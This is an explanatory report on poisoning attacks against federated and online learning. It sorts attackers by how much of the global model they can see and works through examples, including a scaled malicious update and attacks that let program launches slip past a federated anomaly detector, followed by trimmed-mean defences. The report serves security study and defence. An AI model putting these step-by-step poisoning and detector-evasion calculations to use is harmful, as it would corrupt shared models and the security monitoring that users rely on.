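# What poisoning adversaries know about the global model in federated and online learning

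## How a shared model learns from many contributors, and how it can be poisoned

Many machine-learning models learn from data that belong to a large number of people or organisations. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns from what its users type, a spam filter learns from newly arrived mail, and a group of hospitals may train one model on records that none of them can hand over. The contributors share a single model, called the global model, and a server coordinates its training. Each contributor has some influence over the result, so an attacker who poses as an ordinary contributor, or takes over the device of one, can corrupt the model for everybody. Security researchers call this poisoning. The damage an attacker can do depends partly on how much of the global model they can see, which in turn depends on how the training runs.

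### What passes between contributors and server

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes two common arrangements, data aggregation and federated learning. In both, training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server combines what the contributors (clients) send and produces a new global model.

In data aggregation, clients send their data to a server, which has access to every example, pools them into one dataset and does all the training. Clients can't see each other's data or the training. The operator decides how much access they have to the finished model, and may keep it on the server and answer queries through an interface, or send each client a copy.

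Federated learning leaves the data where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name at Google, with phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is too private or too bulky to upload. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

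1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi to qualify.
2. The server sends the selected clients a training program and the current parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. Every selected client, honest or not, now holds the global model.
3. Each client trains its copy on its own data and computes an update, the difference between the trained copy and the model it received.
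4. The clients send their updates, and the server combines them. The server can read each update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only the total.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model. Clients selected for the next round receive the new version, and the others do not.

Federated learning protects contributors' data from the server by giving the contributors the model. A server that collects the data itself does not need to share its parameters.

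### Federated averaging

The formula by which the server combines the updates is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted mean, federated averaging, and it remains the ordinary choice. All 14 platforms listed by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, support it, and for 11 of them the list shows no security guarantee against poisoned updates. In symbols:

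$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

Here $G_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $w_i$ is that client's share of the training examples held by the clients in the round. Some versions multiply the sum by a server learning rate, which controls how far the model moves in one round.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently at 2.0, and three clients. (Real models have far more parameters, but the server does the same sum for each.)

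| Client | Examples | Weight | Parameter after local training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +0.10 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.30 |

The weighted updates add up to −0.05, so the new global model has the value 1.95. The model moves in the direction of client C's update because C has most of the data, even though A's update was twice as large.

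If the server trusts each client's report of how much data it has, a client can gain influence by overstating the amount. Suppose A claims 900 examples instead of 100. Its weight rises to one half, and the same three updates now produce 2.42. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for attacks on federated learning, prevents this by weighting all clients equally. The result is then 2.33 regardless of the claimed counts, but A's weight is one third, compared with one tenth under honest reporting.

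### Training that does not stop

In online training, the operator keeps updating the model as new data arrive, rather than training it once on a fixed dataset. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, observed that most earlier work on data poisoning had assumed a fixed dataset, and set out to study attacks on models that learn from a stream of data.

The main difference between poisoning a fixed dataset and poisoning an online learner is feedback. An attacker has to choose all the poison for a fixed dataset in advance, but with an online learner they can make one contribution, see how it changes the model, and choose the next one accordingly. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) formalises this as a control problem. At each step the attacker weighs how much to alter the current batch of data against how far the model still is from the one they want,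 while accounting for future data and the effect of earlier alterations. Solving the problem exactly is demanding, but the same study found that a simple greedy strategy can come close to the exact solution. If that holds widely, knowing the model's current state is more useful to an attacker than a good forecast of future data.

However, attacks on online learners are not always reactive. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "semi-online" attacker knows the entire stream beforehand, can insert poison anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. A "fully-online" attacker knows the stream only up to the present, can insert poison only at certain points, and wants the model to perform badly throughout. The fully-online attacker is more realistic for a running service.

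In the documented cases of real poisoning, the attackers made their poison after the model's release and relied on its continual updating. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists three kinds of target: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours of conversation with Twitter users; Google's Gmail spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead it; and the malware service VirusTotal, where somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family. The list is short, according to NIST, because poisoning requires some control over training, which is hard to get.

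Federated learning runs in repeated rounds, which can give an attacker this feedback, but how much the attacker gets depends on who the clients are.

### Phones and hospitals

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federated learning, which involves very many phones or other devices, from cross-silo federated learning, which involves a few organisations. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" recogniser use cross-device learning. Proposed uses of cross-silo learning include drug discovery, reinsurance and medical image analysis.

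| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | a million to ten billion devices | typically 2 to 100 organisations |
| Taking part in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most of them |
| How often one client takes part | probably once per training task | potentially every round |
| One malicious client | may be insignificant | may have enormous impact |

A single hospital can therefore watch the global model change from round to round and adjust its contributions, but a single phone mostly cannot. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server picks a random tenth of the clients each round, the chance that it picks a given client five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. An attacker who wants a continuous view of a phone-based system needs many phones, so that at least one is usually in the round.

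There is also some disagreement about whether such systems count as online. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write that participants keep updating a federated model throughout its deployment, so a malicious one always has another opportunity to attack. Avent and colleagues describe a workflow that looks more like a series of separate projects. Training runs for one to ten days, engineers evaluate the candidate models, and the chosen model then goes through an ordinary staged release. The versions that phones receive during training make no live predictions for users. In this workflow, an attacker who takes part in training sees intermediate versions of the model but sees the released version only when everyone else does.

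### Two aims and two routes

NIST defines poisoning as an attack during training, unlike attacks that trick a finished model with a doctored input. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts adversaries into participants, the server, and outsiders who intercept messages or use the finished service. The poisoners discussed here are participants.

Some attackers try to lower the model's accuracy across the board or keep training from converging. These are called untargeted, or availability, attacks. They are comparatively easy to notice because the ordinary accuracy figures fall. In federated learning, they usually require control of a large percentage of the clients, according to NIST.

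Other attackers plant a backdoor, which makes the model commit one chosen error and otherwise work normally. In examples from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird, and a keyboard completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Those backdoors respond to features that occur naturally, while others respond to a trigger that the attacker has to add to the input, such as a small patch of pixels. Because the model performs normally on all other inputs, its overall accuracy is little help in detecting the backdoor. NIST reserves "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger pattern and calls errors on a few specific inputs "targeted poisoning", while Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. Causing a chosen error also overlaps with the aim of degrading the model generally, since an error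 that affects a large enough share of inputs is a general loss of accuracy.

An attacker can pursue either aim through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples, for instance by attaching wrong labels, but leaves the training procedure alone. This works under both data aggregation and federated learning. In model poisoning, the attacker skips honest training and sends the server an altered update. This occurs mainly in federated learning, since clients under data aggregation send no updates to alter, although a supplier of the model or its code could also tamper with it. These terms are not quite settled either, and Kirichenko and colleagues use them interchangeably.

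The three clients above show why the second route is more direct. Suppose A wants the parameter to be 5.0. If A trains on mislabelled data, its update might be +2.0, which at a weight of 0.1 moves the global model by only 0.2. But A has the current model, so it can calculate that the parameter must change by 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. It divides this by its weight of 0.1 and sends an update of 30. With the honest updates from B and C added, the new value is 4.85. If the server selects A again and sends it the new model, A can subtract its own share and learn that the other two together contributed −0.15, which is a reasonable first guess at their next contribution.

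Experiments show a similar gap between the routes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced model poisoning, tested both on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. To make the backdoor work half the time, they needed 8 malicious participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning. This fifty-to-one ratio comes from a single task and a server that averaged whatever it received. It would shrink if the server limited the size of updates, which would also rule out the update of 30. One would still expect model poisoning to need fewer participants, because in federated learning every poisoned dataset leads to some update that the attacker could also have sent directly.

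### Goal, knowledge, capability

Most of what matters about a poisoning attack is in its threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Chen and colleagues divide their discussion of threat models into these three parts, and NIST uses the same three, along with the stage of learning at which the attack takes place.

The attacker's goal is one of the aims above. Their capability is how many clients they control, how often those clients take part, and what they can alter. In the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, the attacker controls the local data, the local training procedure and its settings, and the finished update, and can change all of these between rounds, but does not control the server's aggregation or the honest clients. Small changes in assumed capability can make an attack implausible. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 100 clients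 are selected at random per round, an attacker must compromise roughly 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having four malicious clients in the round.

This report focuses on what an attacker knows, especially about the global model. The attacker may know nothing about the model, see only its answers to queries, or have all its parameters. Knowledge and capability overlap somewhat. NIST, for example, counts the ability to query a model as a capability, though querying gives the attacker information. But the two can vary independently. Client A calculated its update of 30 by dividing 5.0 − 2.0 by 0.1. Another attacker with the same goal, who also controlled one client and could send any number, would have to estimate the value 2.0 first if they didn't know it.

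## What it means to know the global model

At each round, a poisoning attacker knows certain things and has to decide what to send. One can therefore treat an attack as a function from the attacker's knowledge to their contribution:

$$c_t = h(K_t), \qquad c_t \in C_t$$

Here $K_t$ is everything the attacker knows at round $t$, $c_t$ is what they submit (a batch of training examples or a model update), and $C_t$ is the set of things they can submit. The attacker picks the function $h$ to suit their goal. When client A calculated its update of 30, $K_t$ contained the parameter's value and A's own weight, and $C_t$ contained every number.

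The notation can also be used to test whether one attacker knows more than another. If an attacker can calculate $K'$ from $K$, then having $K$ is at least as good as having $K'$, since the attacker can do the calculation and run any attack that $K'$ permits.

### Six levels of knowledge

Let $f(x; G_t)$ be the global model's output for an input $x$. The form of $f$ is the model type, for instance logistic regression or a neural network with particular layers, and $G_t$ stands for the parameters at round $t$. Training also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that the operator chooses, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). With these terms, one can list what an attacker might know about the model, roughly from least to most:

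| Level | What the attacker knows at round $t$ | Example: a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Neither the model type, the parameters nor any output | A filter exists |
| Labels from queries | The predicted class for inputs of their choice | "Spam" |
| Scores from queries | The whole output $f(x; G_t)$ for inputs of their choice | "Spam, 0.83" |
| Model type and hyperparameters | The form of $f$ and the training settings, but not $G_t$ | Logistic regression on word counts, learning rate 0.01 |
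| Parameters from an earlier round | $f$ and $G_s$ for some $s < t$ | Last month's weight for every word |
| Current parameters | $f$ and $G_t$ | Today's weight for every word |

From here on, a no-box adversary is an attacker with no access to the model. A weak adversary can query the model and see labels or scores but does not hold the parameters, and may or may not know the model type and hyperparameters. A strong adversary holds either the current parameters or those from the previous round.

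The list is not a strict ranking, because one kind of knowledge doesn't always include another. Scores include labels, because the attacker can pick the class with the highest score, while a label of "spam" could come from a score of 0.51 or 0.99. But an attacker who knows only the model type, perhaps from a company's blog post, can't work out any of the model's outputs. Old parameters give only an approximation of the current outputs, and it gets worse as the model changes. In the three-client example, the global model moved from 2.0 to 1.95 in one honest round. An attacker who still believed the old value would misjudge the distance to a target of 5.0 by less than 2%. That error hardly matters, but the error after fifty rounds might.

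A federated client gets the current parameters whenever the server selects it, so old parameters matter less to it than to an attacker who has to prepare poisoned data in advance. They also matter more to an attacker who contributes data to an operator that retrains every day but sends out copies of the model once a month than they do to the client.

### What parameters give that queries do not

A strong adversary, who holds $f$ and $G_t$, can calculate $f(x; G_t)$ for any $x$, and so can answer any query a weak adversary might send, even if the weak adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers. The strong adversary can therefore simulate the whole exchange locally and, for the same $C_t$, do at least as much damage.

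To know the global model, an attacker needs its parameters and everything else required to run it. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), a study of attacks that infer who was in the training data, accordingly defines white-box access as the architecture, the parameters and any hyperparameter needed for prediction. The attacker's queries must also reach the same model. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), the model that answers users on a device in production federated learning is different from the one being trained there, so querying it teaches an attacker nothing about the model in training. "Nothing" seems too strong if the model in use is an earlier release of the one in training, because its answers would be out of date but still informative.

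An attacker who can query a model cannot always learn its parameters. If the model is $f(x; G) = Gx$, the attacker can send $x = 1$ and the output is the parameter $G$. But if the model is $f(x; a, b) = abx$, the output is $6x$ both when $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ and when $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions.

A poisoner has reason to care about the difference, because the two versions learn differently. Suppose the attacker contributes one poisoned example, $x = 1$ with the false answer 0, and the server takes one training step on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.01:

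| | Before the step | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | After the step | Output for $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $a = 2$, $b = 3$ | −0.18 | −0.12 | $a = 1.82$, $b = 2.88$ | 5.24 |
| Version 2 | $a = 1$, $b = 6$ | −0.36 | −0.06 | $a = 0.64$, $b = 5.94$ | 3.80 |

The same poison moves the output by 0.76 in one case and by 2.20 in the other. A strong adversary can calculate the change before contributing anything, while a weak adversary has to contribute the example and query the model again after the round. In many real neural networks, one can also double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing any output.

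The changes in the table come from the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how quickly the error rises or falls as that parameter changes. Training consists largely of small steps against the gradient, so an attacker who can compute it can rehearse the server's next step and choose the poison that has the most effect. Parameters give the gradient directly. With scores alone, an attacker can estimate something related, how the output changes with the *input*, by altering one input value at a time. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels this takes 3,073 queries per estimate. They have no comparable way of altering the server's parameters one at a time. (They may be able to build an approximate copy of the model from its answers, in which case the gap narrows.)

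An attacker can also probe a private copy of the model without being detected. The operator of a query interface can log queries, charge for them, limit their rate, or block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical images. It can do none of this once the attacker has the parameters, and the only limit on probing is then the attacker's computing power. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) describes clients as having unlimited access to snapshots of the model, whereas an outsider has only query access and any communications they can intercept.

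### Knowledge of things other than the model

Besides the global model, $K_t$ can include the other contributors' data or updates, the aggregation rule, any filter the server applies to contributions, and the data that will arrive later. NIST adds the feature representation, which is how the system turns raw material such as an email or a medical record into numerical inputs for the model. This representation matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction often comes before training.

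*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* writes out an attack as a function, which makes it easy to see how these things differ. The learner has a known learning rate, and the attack takes six inputs:

- the model's initial parameters;
- the stream of clean data;
- the number of examples the attacker may insert;
- the set of examples that the server's filter accepts;
- the target model;
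- how close to the target the attacker needs to get.

The function returns a poisoned stream, and only two of its inputs, the initial parameters and the learning rate, are knowledge of the model. The clean stream is other people's data, including data that haven't arrived yet. The number of insertions is a capability, and the last two inputs describe the attacker's goal. The attacker's awareness of the filter is part of $K_t$, while the restriction the filter imposes is part of $C_t$.

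One of these kinds of knowledge can sometimes replace another. The learner in that study updates its parameters by a fixed formula after each example, so an attacker who knows the starting parameters, the learning rate and every example so far can calculate the current parameters without seeing the model again. An attacker who also knows the future examples can calculate all the later parameters. A federated client, by contrast, receives the current parameters from the server but has seen almost none of the data that produced them.

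Researchers disagree about how much of this extra knowledge to assume the attacker has. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule but has benign data only from the clients it controls, because access to everyone's data is impractical. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) considers it unrealistic for the attacker to know even the server's aggregation mechanism, so it singles out attacks that need only what a client can see.

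### Knowledge without capability, and the reverse

An attacker who has a perfect copy of the global model, refreshed every round, but controls no contributor has an empty $C_t$ and cannot poison the model. They might use the parameters to find inputs that the finished model gets wrong, or to infer something about the training data, but those are different attacks. If they later gain control of one client, their knowledge immediately becomes useful for poisoning. NIST makes the related point that read access to the training data, code or parameters may be crucial to an attack even when the attacker cannot modify them.

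An attacker who controls many contributors but cannot see the model can still do damage, because some poisoning attacks require no knowledge of the parameters. One standard attack reverses the order of the labels, so that in a ten-class problem class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. An attacker who supplied nearly all the training data would hardly need to see the model, since training would pull it towards their examples whatever its initial parameters.

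How much damage such an attacker does with a realistic number of clients is an empirical question. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare an attacker who can only corrupt local data, on 0.1% of clients, with one who breaks into devices, reads the parameters and sends altered updates, on 0.01% of clients. They treat these percentages as roughly the most that each kind of attacker could manage in practice. With a server that simply averages the updates, the global model's accuracy was:

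| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The attacker who knew the model's parameters did more harm than the data poisoner, with a tenth of the clients. The difference can't be attributed to knowledge alone, because that attacker could also send any update, which a data poisoner cannot do. The data poisoner does know the aggregation rule and, in some of the experiments, the model architecture.

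To measure how much knowledge alone helps an attacker, one would keep $C_t$ the same and change only $K_t$, for example by giving the data poisoner the parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues list that combination among their eight possible threat models but set it aside as unreasonable, arguing that anyone who has broken into enough phones to follow the model could use the stronger attack of altering updates. That argument is fair for phones but doesn't apply to data aggregation, where an operator may send every contributor a copy of the model and accept only data in return. In that setting, an attacker who knows all the parameters but can only poison data would be quite ordinary.

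They also rule out a no-box attacker who adapts from round to round, because an attacker who sees nothing of the model has nothing to adapt to. That follows from their definition, but their scheme has no category for a weak adversary, who could adapt by querying each new version of the model.

### No-box, black-box and white-box

Terms for levels of knowledge vary a good deal between authors. Shejwalkar and colleagues use two categories for the global model. A no-box attacker doesn't know its architecture, parameters or outputs, and a white-box attacker knows its parameters and outputs whenever the server selects at least one client they control. Avent and colleagues use three. Their black-box attacker can't inspect the parameters but may see pairs of inputs and outputs, their "stale" white-box attacker has an old version of the model, and their white-box attacker can inspect the parameters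 directly. The taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers machine learning in general and divides attackers by their knowledge of the whole system, including the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Avent and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | No-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Answers to queries | No category | Black-box | Black-box |
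| Architecture, but not parameters | No-box in some experiments | Black-box | Gray-box |
| Parameters from an earlier round | No separate category | Stale white-box | No separate category |
| Current parameters, but not others' data | White-box | White-box | Gray-box |
| Current parameters and all training data | White-box, with "full" knowledge of data | White-box | White-box |

The fifth row describes a typical malicious client in federated learning. Two of the three sources would call this client white-box. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and "gray-box" for one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. A reader who applied NIST's definition to a federated learning paper would assume that a "white-box" attacker had seen every client's data.

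The term "black-box" is too broad. NIST uses it both for attackers who have query access and for attackers who know nothing at all. The separate term "no-box" is worth keeping for attackers who know nothing, because a defence that works against them might fail against attackers who can query the model.

Researchers who agree on the definitions can disagree about which case is normal. Avent and colleagues write that attackers in federated learning generally have some access to the parameters, while Shejwalkar and colleagues call no-box the most practical setting. Peter Kairouz is an author of both works. The two statements are compatible if one distinguishes the device from the person attacking it. A selected phone receives the parameters, but somebody who only types misleading text into its keyboard doesn't see them.

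Some definitions also combine what an attacker knows with what it can do. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* allows a white-box attacker to "leverage or modify" the data, weights and training settings, so "white-box" covers both reading the parameters and tampering with them. Avent and colleagues list inspection of the model among an attacker's capabilities, alongside how often attackers take part and whether they can collude. Grouping these items is harmless as long as each can vary separately, as it can in their list.

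### "Weak" and "strong"

"Weak" and "strong" are even less reliable terms. An adversary can be strong because of what they know about the model, what they know about other contributors, or how much they control, and authors don't always specify which they mean.

The most confusing case is Shejwalkar's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023). It describes four adversaries, who differ in whether they know the benign clients' updates and whether they know the server's aggregation rule. Shejwalkar calls the one who knows neither "the weakest possible adversary" in federated learning. Yet all four can read the global model's parameters in every round and alter their own updates directly, so even the weakest is a strong adversary in the sense defined above. The labels differ because he takes access to the parameters for granted and ranks adversaries by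 what else they have.

*HYDRA-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2024) defines a strong adversary as one who has the benign clients' data as well as the data of the clients they control. In the same description of the threat, it also calls the adversary "strong enough" to manipulate updates directly, which is a capability rather than knowledge.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* calls its semi-online attacker "strong" and treats the fully-online one as weaker, although both have white-box access. The two attackers therefore differ in their knowledge of the future and their control over the stream, but not in their knowledge of the model. Avent and colleagues use "stronger adversary" to mean one who can take part in every round.

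None of these uses is wrong, but results about "strong" adversaries from different papers can't be pooled without checking what information each adversary had. For example, if a defence holds up against an attacker who knows the whole future stream, we learn little about how much worse a weaker attacker would have done if it had to query the model instead of reading its parameters.

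## A worked example: one anomaly detector, two adversaries

The effect of knowledge alone is easiest to see in a model simple enough to work through by hand. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, studied one in SHERPA, an EU-funded project on how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights. The model, a table of counts, flags suspicious computer activity by looking at which programs start which others. Kirichenko and colleagues devised three poisoning attacks on it, and a follow-up study tested defences.

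### How the detector scores a launch

Programs often start other programs, as when a browser opens a PDF reader. The first program is called the parent and the second the child. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the most reliable warning sign in past attacks is a common parent starting a common child that it rarely starts. For example, Microsoft Word starts many programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word starting the command prompt is a strong sign of a phishing attack.

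The detector gives each pair of programs a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{joint count} \times \text{total}}{\text{parent count} \times \text{child count}}$$

The joint count is the number of times this parent started this child. The parent count is the number of times the parent started anything, the child count is the number of times anything started the child, and the total is the number of launches. The full formula also adds smoothing constants to the counts, but the examples below omit them.

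The score is the number of times a pair occurs divided by the number of times it would occur by chance, and a low score is suspicious. Suppose the clients together record 22,478,835 launches, with one program as the parent in 50,000 of them and another as the child in 30,000. If programs started each other at random, this pair would occur about 67 times (50,000 × 30,000 / 22,478,835). If it occurs once, its score is about 0.015.

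Rare programs don't trigger the detector, which is useful because installers and updates launch many of them. For example, a parent and a child that were each launched only ten times would score about 225,000 if they occurred together once.

The detector then sorts launches into anomaly categories according to how low their score ranks among all launches. The attack study and the defence study number the categories differently:

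| Position in the ranking, from the lowest score | Category in the attack study | Category in the defence study |
|---|---|---|
| above 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20 | 3 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 30 | 4 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 40 | 5 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 50 | 6 |

Further categories continue the pattern. Category 1 contains ordinary behaviour, and higher numbers are more suspicious.

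Each client keeps a table of the pairs it has observed and sends it to the server at regular intervals. The server adds up the tables and returns the sum, the global table, to every client. This federated learning procedure produces the same table as data aggregation, where the server collects the raw events and counts them itself. Because the server takes a sum rather than an average, nothing limits how much one client can contribute.

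### One attacker among 247 clients

Kirichenko and colleagues ran their attacks on real data from 247 clients, each of which recorded its launches for 24 hours. The global table contained 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 different pairs. The average client contributed 91,007 launches, but one contributed 5,610,402, about a quarter of the total. Such volumes can be legitimate, since a software developer's machine may launch thousands of short-lived programs while compiling code. They also make it hard to tell when a contribution is suspiciously large.

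The attacker has taken over a common program on a victim's machine and wants to use it to start another common program, but the detector would flag that launch. The attacker controls one client for one round. Before starting the second program, they alter the table that this client sends to the server, so that the next global table will make the pair of programs look normal on every machine in the network.

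The follow-up study, *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020), also lists access to the previous round's global model among the attacker's capabilities, which makes the attacker a strong adversary. Kirichenko and colleagues assume that the attacker has worked out how the detector operates by studying the local table on the compromised machine. That assumption seems a little generous, because a table of counts doesn't contain the scoring formula. The attacker would presumably have to get the formula from the detector's software or from a publication. The attacker does not know what the other clients will send next.

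The most direct attack is to report extra launches of the target pair. The attacker uses the global table to calculate how many are needed to move the pair into the desired category. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen rare pairs, of which they list ten. With the exact number, the attack succeeded in about half of the cases, and with 20% more it always succeeded. The exact number should succeed about half the time because it puts the score right at the old threshold, and the honest clients' new counts are about as likely to push the score below that threshold as above it.

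If the parent or child count is only in the tens of thousands, an attacker needs a few hundred or a few thousand launches, far fewer than the 91,007 that an average client reports. But for the pair postgres.exe and conhost.exe, reaching category 20 took 13,683 launches and reaching category 1 took 145,920. The client that Kirichenko and colleagues used for this test normally reported 93,423 launches in total. An attacker who can read the thresholds can decide whether reaching the lowest category is worth the extra exposure.

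Another way to raise the score is to reduce the parent and child counts. The attacker can't stop honest clients from reporting launches, so Kirichenko and colleagues inserted negative numbers into the attacker's table. This worked in 70% of cases when they aimed for category 1 and in 80% when they aimed for category 20. But the attacker may have to cancel almost all the honest launches and leave just the right remainder.

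To raise the score of the 0.015 pair to 1 by changing only the parent count, the attacker would have to reduce that count from 50,000 to about 750 by reporting about −49,250. If the honest clients then reported 49,000 parent launches instead of 50,000, the new parent count would be −250, and the negative score would put the pair in the most suspicious category. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in some of their trials. A 2% error in the attacker's estimate of the other clients' count ruins this attack but hardly affects one that adds launches with a 20% margin. The server can also defeat the attack by rejecting any table with a negative count, and Marchal and colleagues drop the attack from the follow-up for that reason.

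The last attack lowers the thresholds without altering the target pair. Since the categories depend on rank, an attacker can make the target look more normal by reporting many launches with even lower scores. Kirichenko and colleagues combined the 100 most common parents with the 100 most common children into 10,000 pairs. For each pair they could use, they calculated how many launches the attacker could report while keeping the pair's score below the target's, then reduced that number by 10% to allow for changes in the next round. Common programs suit this attack because they would often appear together by chance, so a pair's score stays low even after a fair number of false launches.

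They tried it on two targets:

| Target pair | False launches | Pairs used | Category before | Category after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe → chrome.exe | 9,047 | 616 | 50 | 30 |
| OfficeClickToRun.exe → rundll32.exe | 345,466 | 3,258 | 40 | 10 |

The 9,047 false launches make up 0.04% of the total, which lifts the target into the ranking's 0.01% to 0.1% band, category 30. The 345,466 make up 1.5%, which lifts it into category 10. Reaching category 1 would take about 10% of all launches, or more than two million. The smaller attack amounts to a tenth of what an average client reports in a day, while the larger one would look normal only if it came from one of the busiest machines. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in both cases the attacker never reports the pair they plan to use.

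### The same attack with and without the global table

All these attacks start from the global table. Marchal and colleagues vary how many clients the attacker controls, but they always let the attacker see the previous round's model. The example below compares this attacker with one who lacks the table, to show how much the table helps the attacker. The example is invented, but its total of 22,478,835 launches is real.

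This example uses the same pair, with a parent count of 50,000, a child count of 30,000 and a joint count of 1, and assumes that category 1 begins at a score of 1. Each adversary controls one client and can report any number of launches. The server builds each global table from new client tables, so false launches don't carry over from one round to the next. The honest clients report the same counts every round.

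The strong adversary knows the counts, so it calculates that the pair needs 66 more launches and reports them. These launches also raise the parent count, the child count and the total, but so little that 66 is still just enough. The new score is 1.0005, and the attack takes one round.

The weak adversary sees only the pair's category. They start with one false launch and double the number each round until the pair reaches category 1:

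| Round | False launches | Score (which the weak adversary can't see) | In category 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 0.07 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 0.13 | No |
| 5 | 16 | 0.25 | No |
| 6 | 32 | 0.49 | No |
| 7 | 64 | 0.97 | No |
| 8 | 128 | 1.92 | Yes |

The weak adversary therefore needs eight rounds and sends 128 false launches, when 66 would have been enough. If a round takes a day, the operator has a week longer to notice something. The pair may pass through intermediate categories on the way, so the adversary can see that they are making progress but not how far they still have to go.

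Testing is risky too. To find out the pair's category, the weak adversary may have to launch it on a machine that runs the detector, and a failed test is the kind of event the detector is designed to report. The strong adversary can look up the pair in their own copy of the table without launching anything.

The weak adversary could avoid the wait by reporting 10,000 launches in the first round, which would give the pair a score of about 94. This would work against a server that adds up whatever it receives, but a single rare pair would then make up about a tenth of the client's table, so even a crude check might catch it. Knowing the counts lets the attacker succeed quickly and precisely with few enough false launches to hide, but it isn't necessary for success against an undefended server.

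The advantage also shrinks if the weak adversary can see scores as well as categories. For a pair like this one, the score rises almost in proportion to the joint count. Suppose the attacker reports 20 false launches as a test and sees the score go from 0.015 to 0.314. Each launch has added about 0.015, so the attacker can calculate that the pair needs 66. They succeed in the second round, with the same number as the strong adversary. This works only if the attacker knows how the score rises and the honest clients' counts stay fairly steady in the meantime. For this attack, seeing scores as well as categories saves six rounds, and seeing the full table saves one more.

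The table is much more useful in the attack that lowers the thresholds. That attack requires the counts for the most common parents and children and the scores of up to 10,000 pairs. The strong adversary can read all of this from the table, while a weak adversary would have to send thousands of queries, many of them about suspicious pairs.

Even the strong adversary has only the previous round's table. Suppose the honest clients report 55,000 launches for the parent and 31,500 for the child in the next round, with the total unchanged. The 66 false launches then give a score of 0.87, and the attack fails. With a 20% margin, the attacker would send 80 and the score would be 1.05. In this example, the attacker sends 14 extra launches because it doesn't know the other clients' next contributions. Not knowing the current counts adds seven rounds, and 62 launches in the last round.

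### Defences, and an attacker with several clients

Marchal and colleagues tested the attacks against several defences, using a larger set of clients. The attacker planned each attack with a global table built from 3,147 client tables of 15 September 2020. The server then combined the 3,149 tables of the following day, so the test includes a real day's change in the honest clients' behaviour. The attacker also had the previous table as the defended server would have produced it, and so could account for the defence.

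The targets were five rare pairs in categories 6 and 7 (in the defence study's numbering). With no defence, a single attacker who reported extra launches moved four of them to category 1 and the fifth to category 2.

One defence is the trimmed mean, which discards the largest counts for each pair before combining the rest. Discarding the top 10% made almost no difference. Between one and five honest clients had reported each of the five rare pairs, so with the attacker there were at most six counts per pair. Ten percent of six is less than one, so the server discarded nothing. Trimming 30% protected the three pairs that at least three honest clients had reported, and trimming 50% protected all five.

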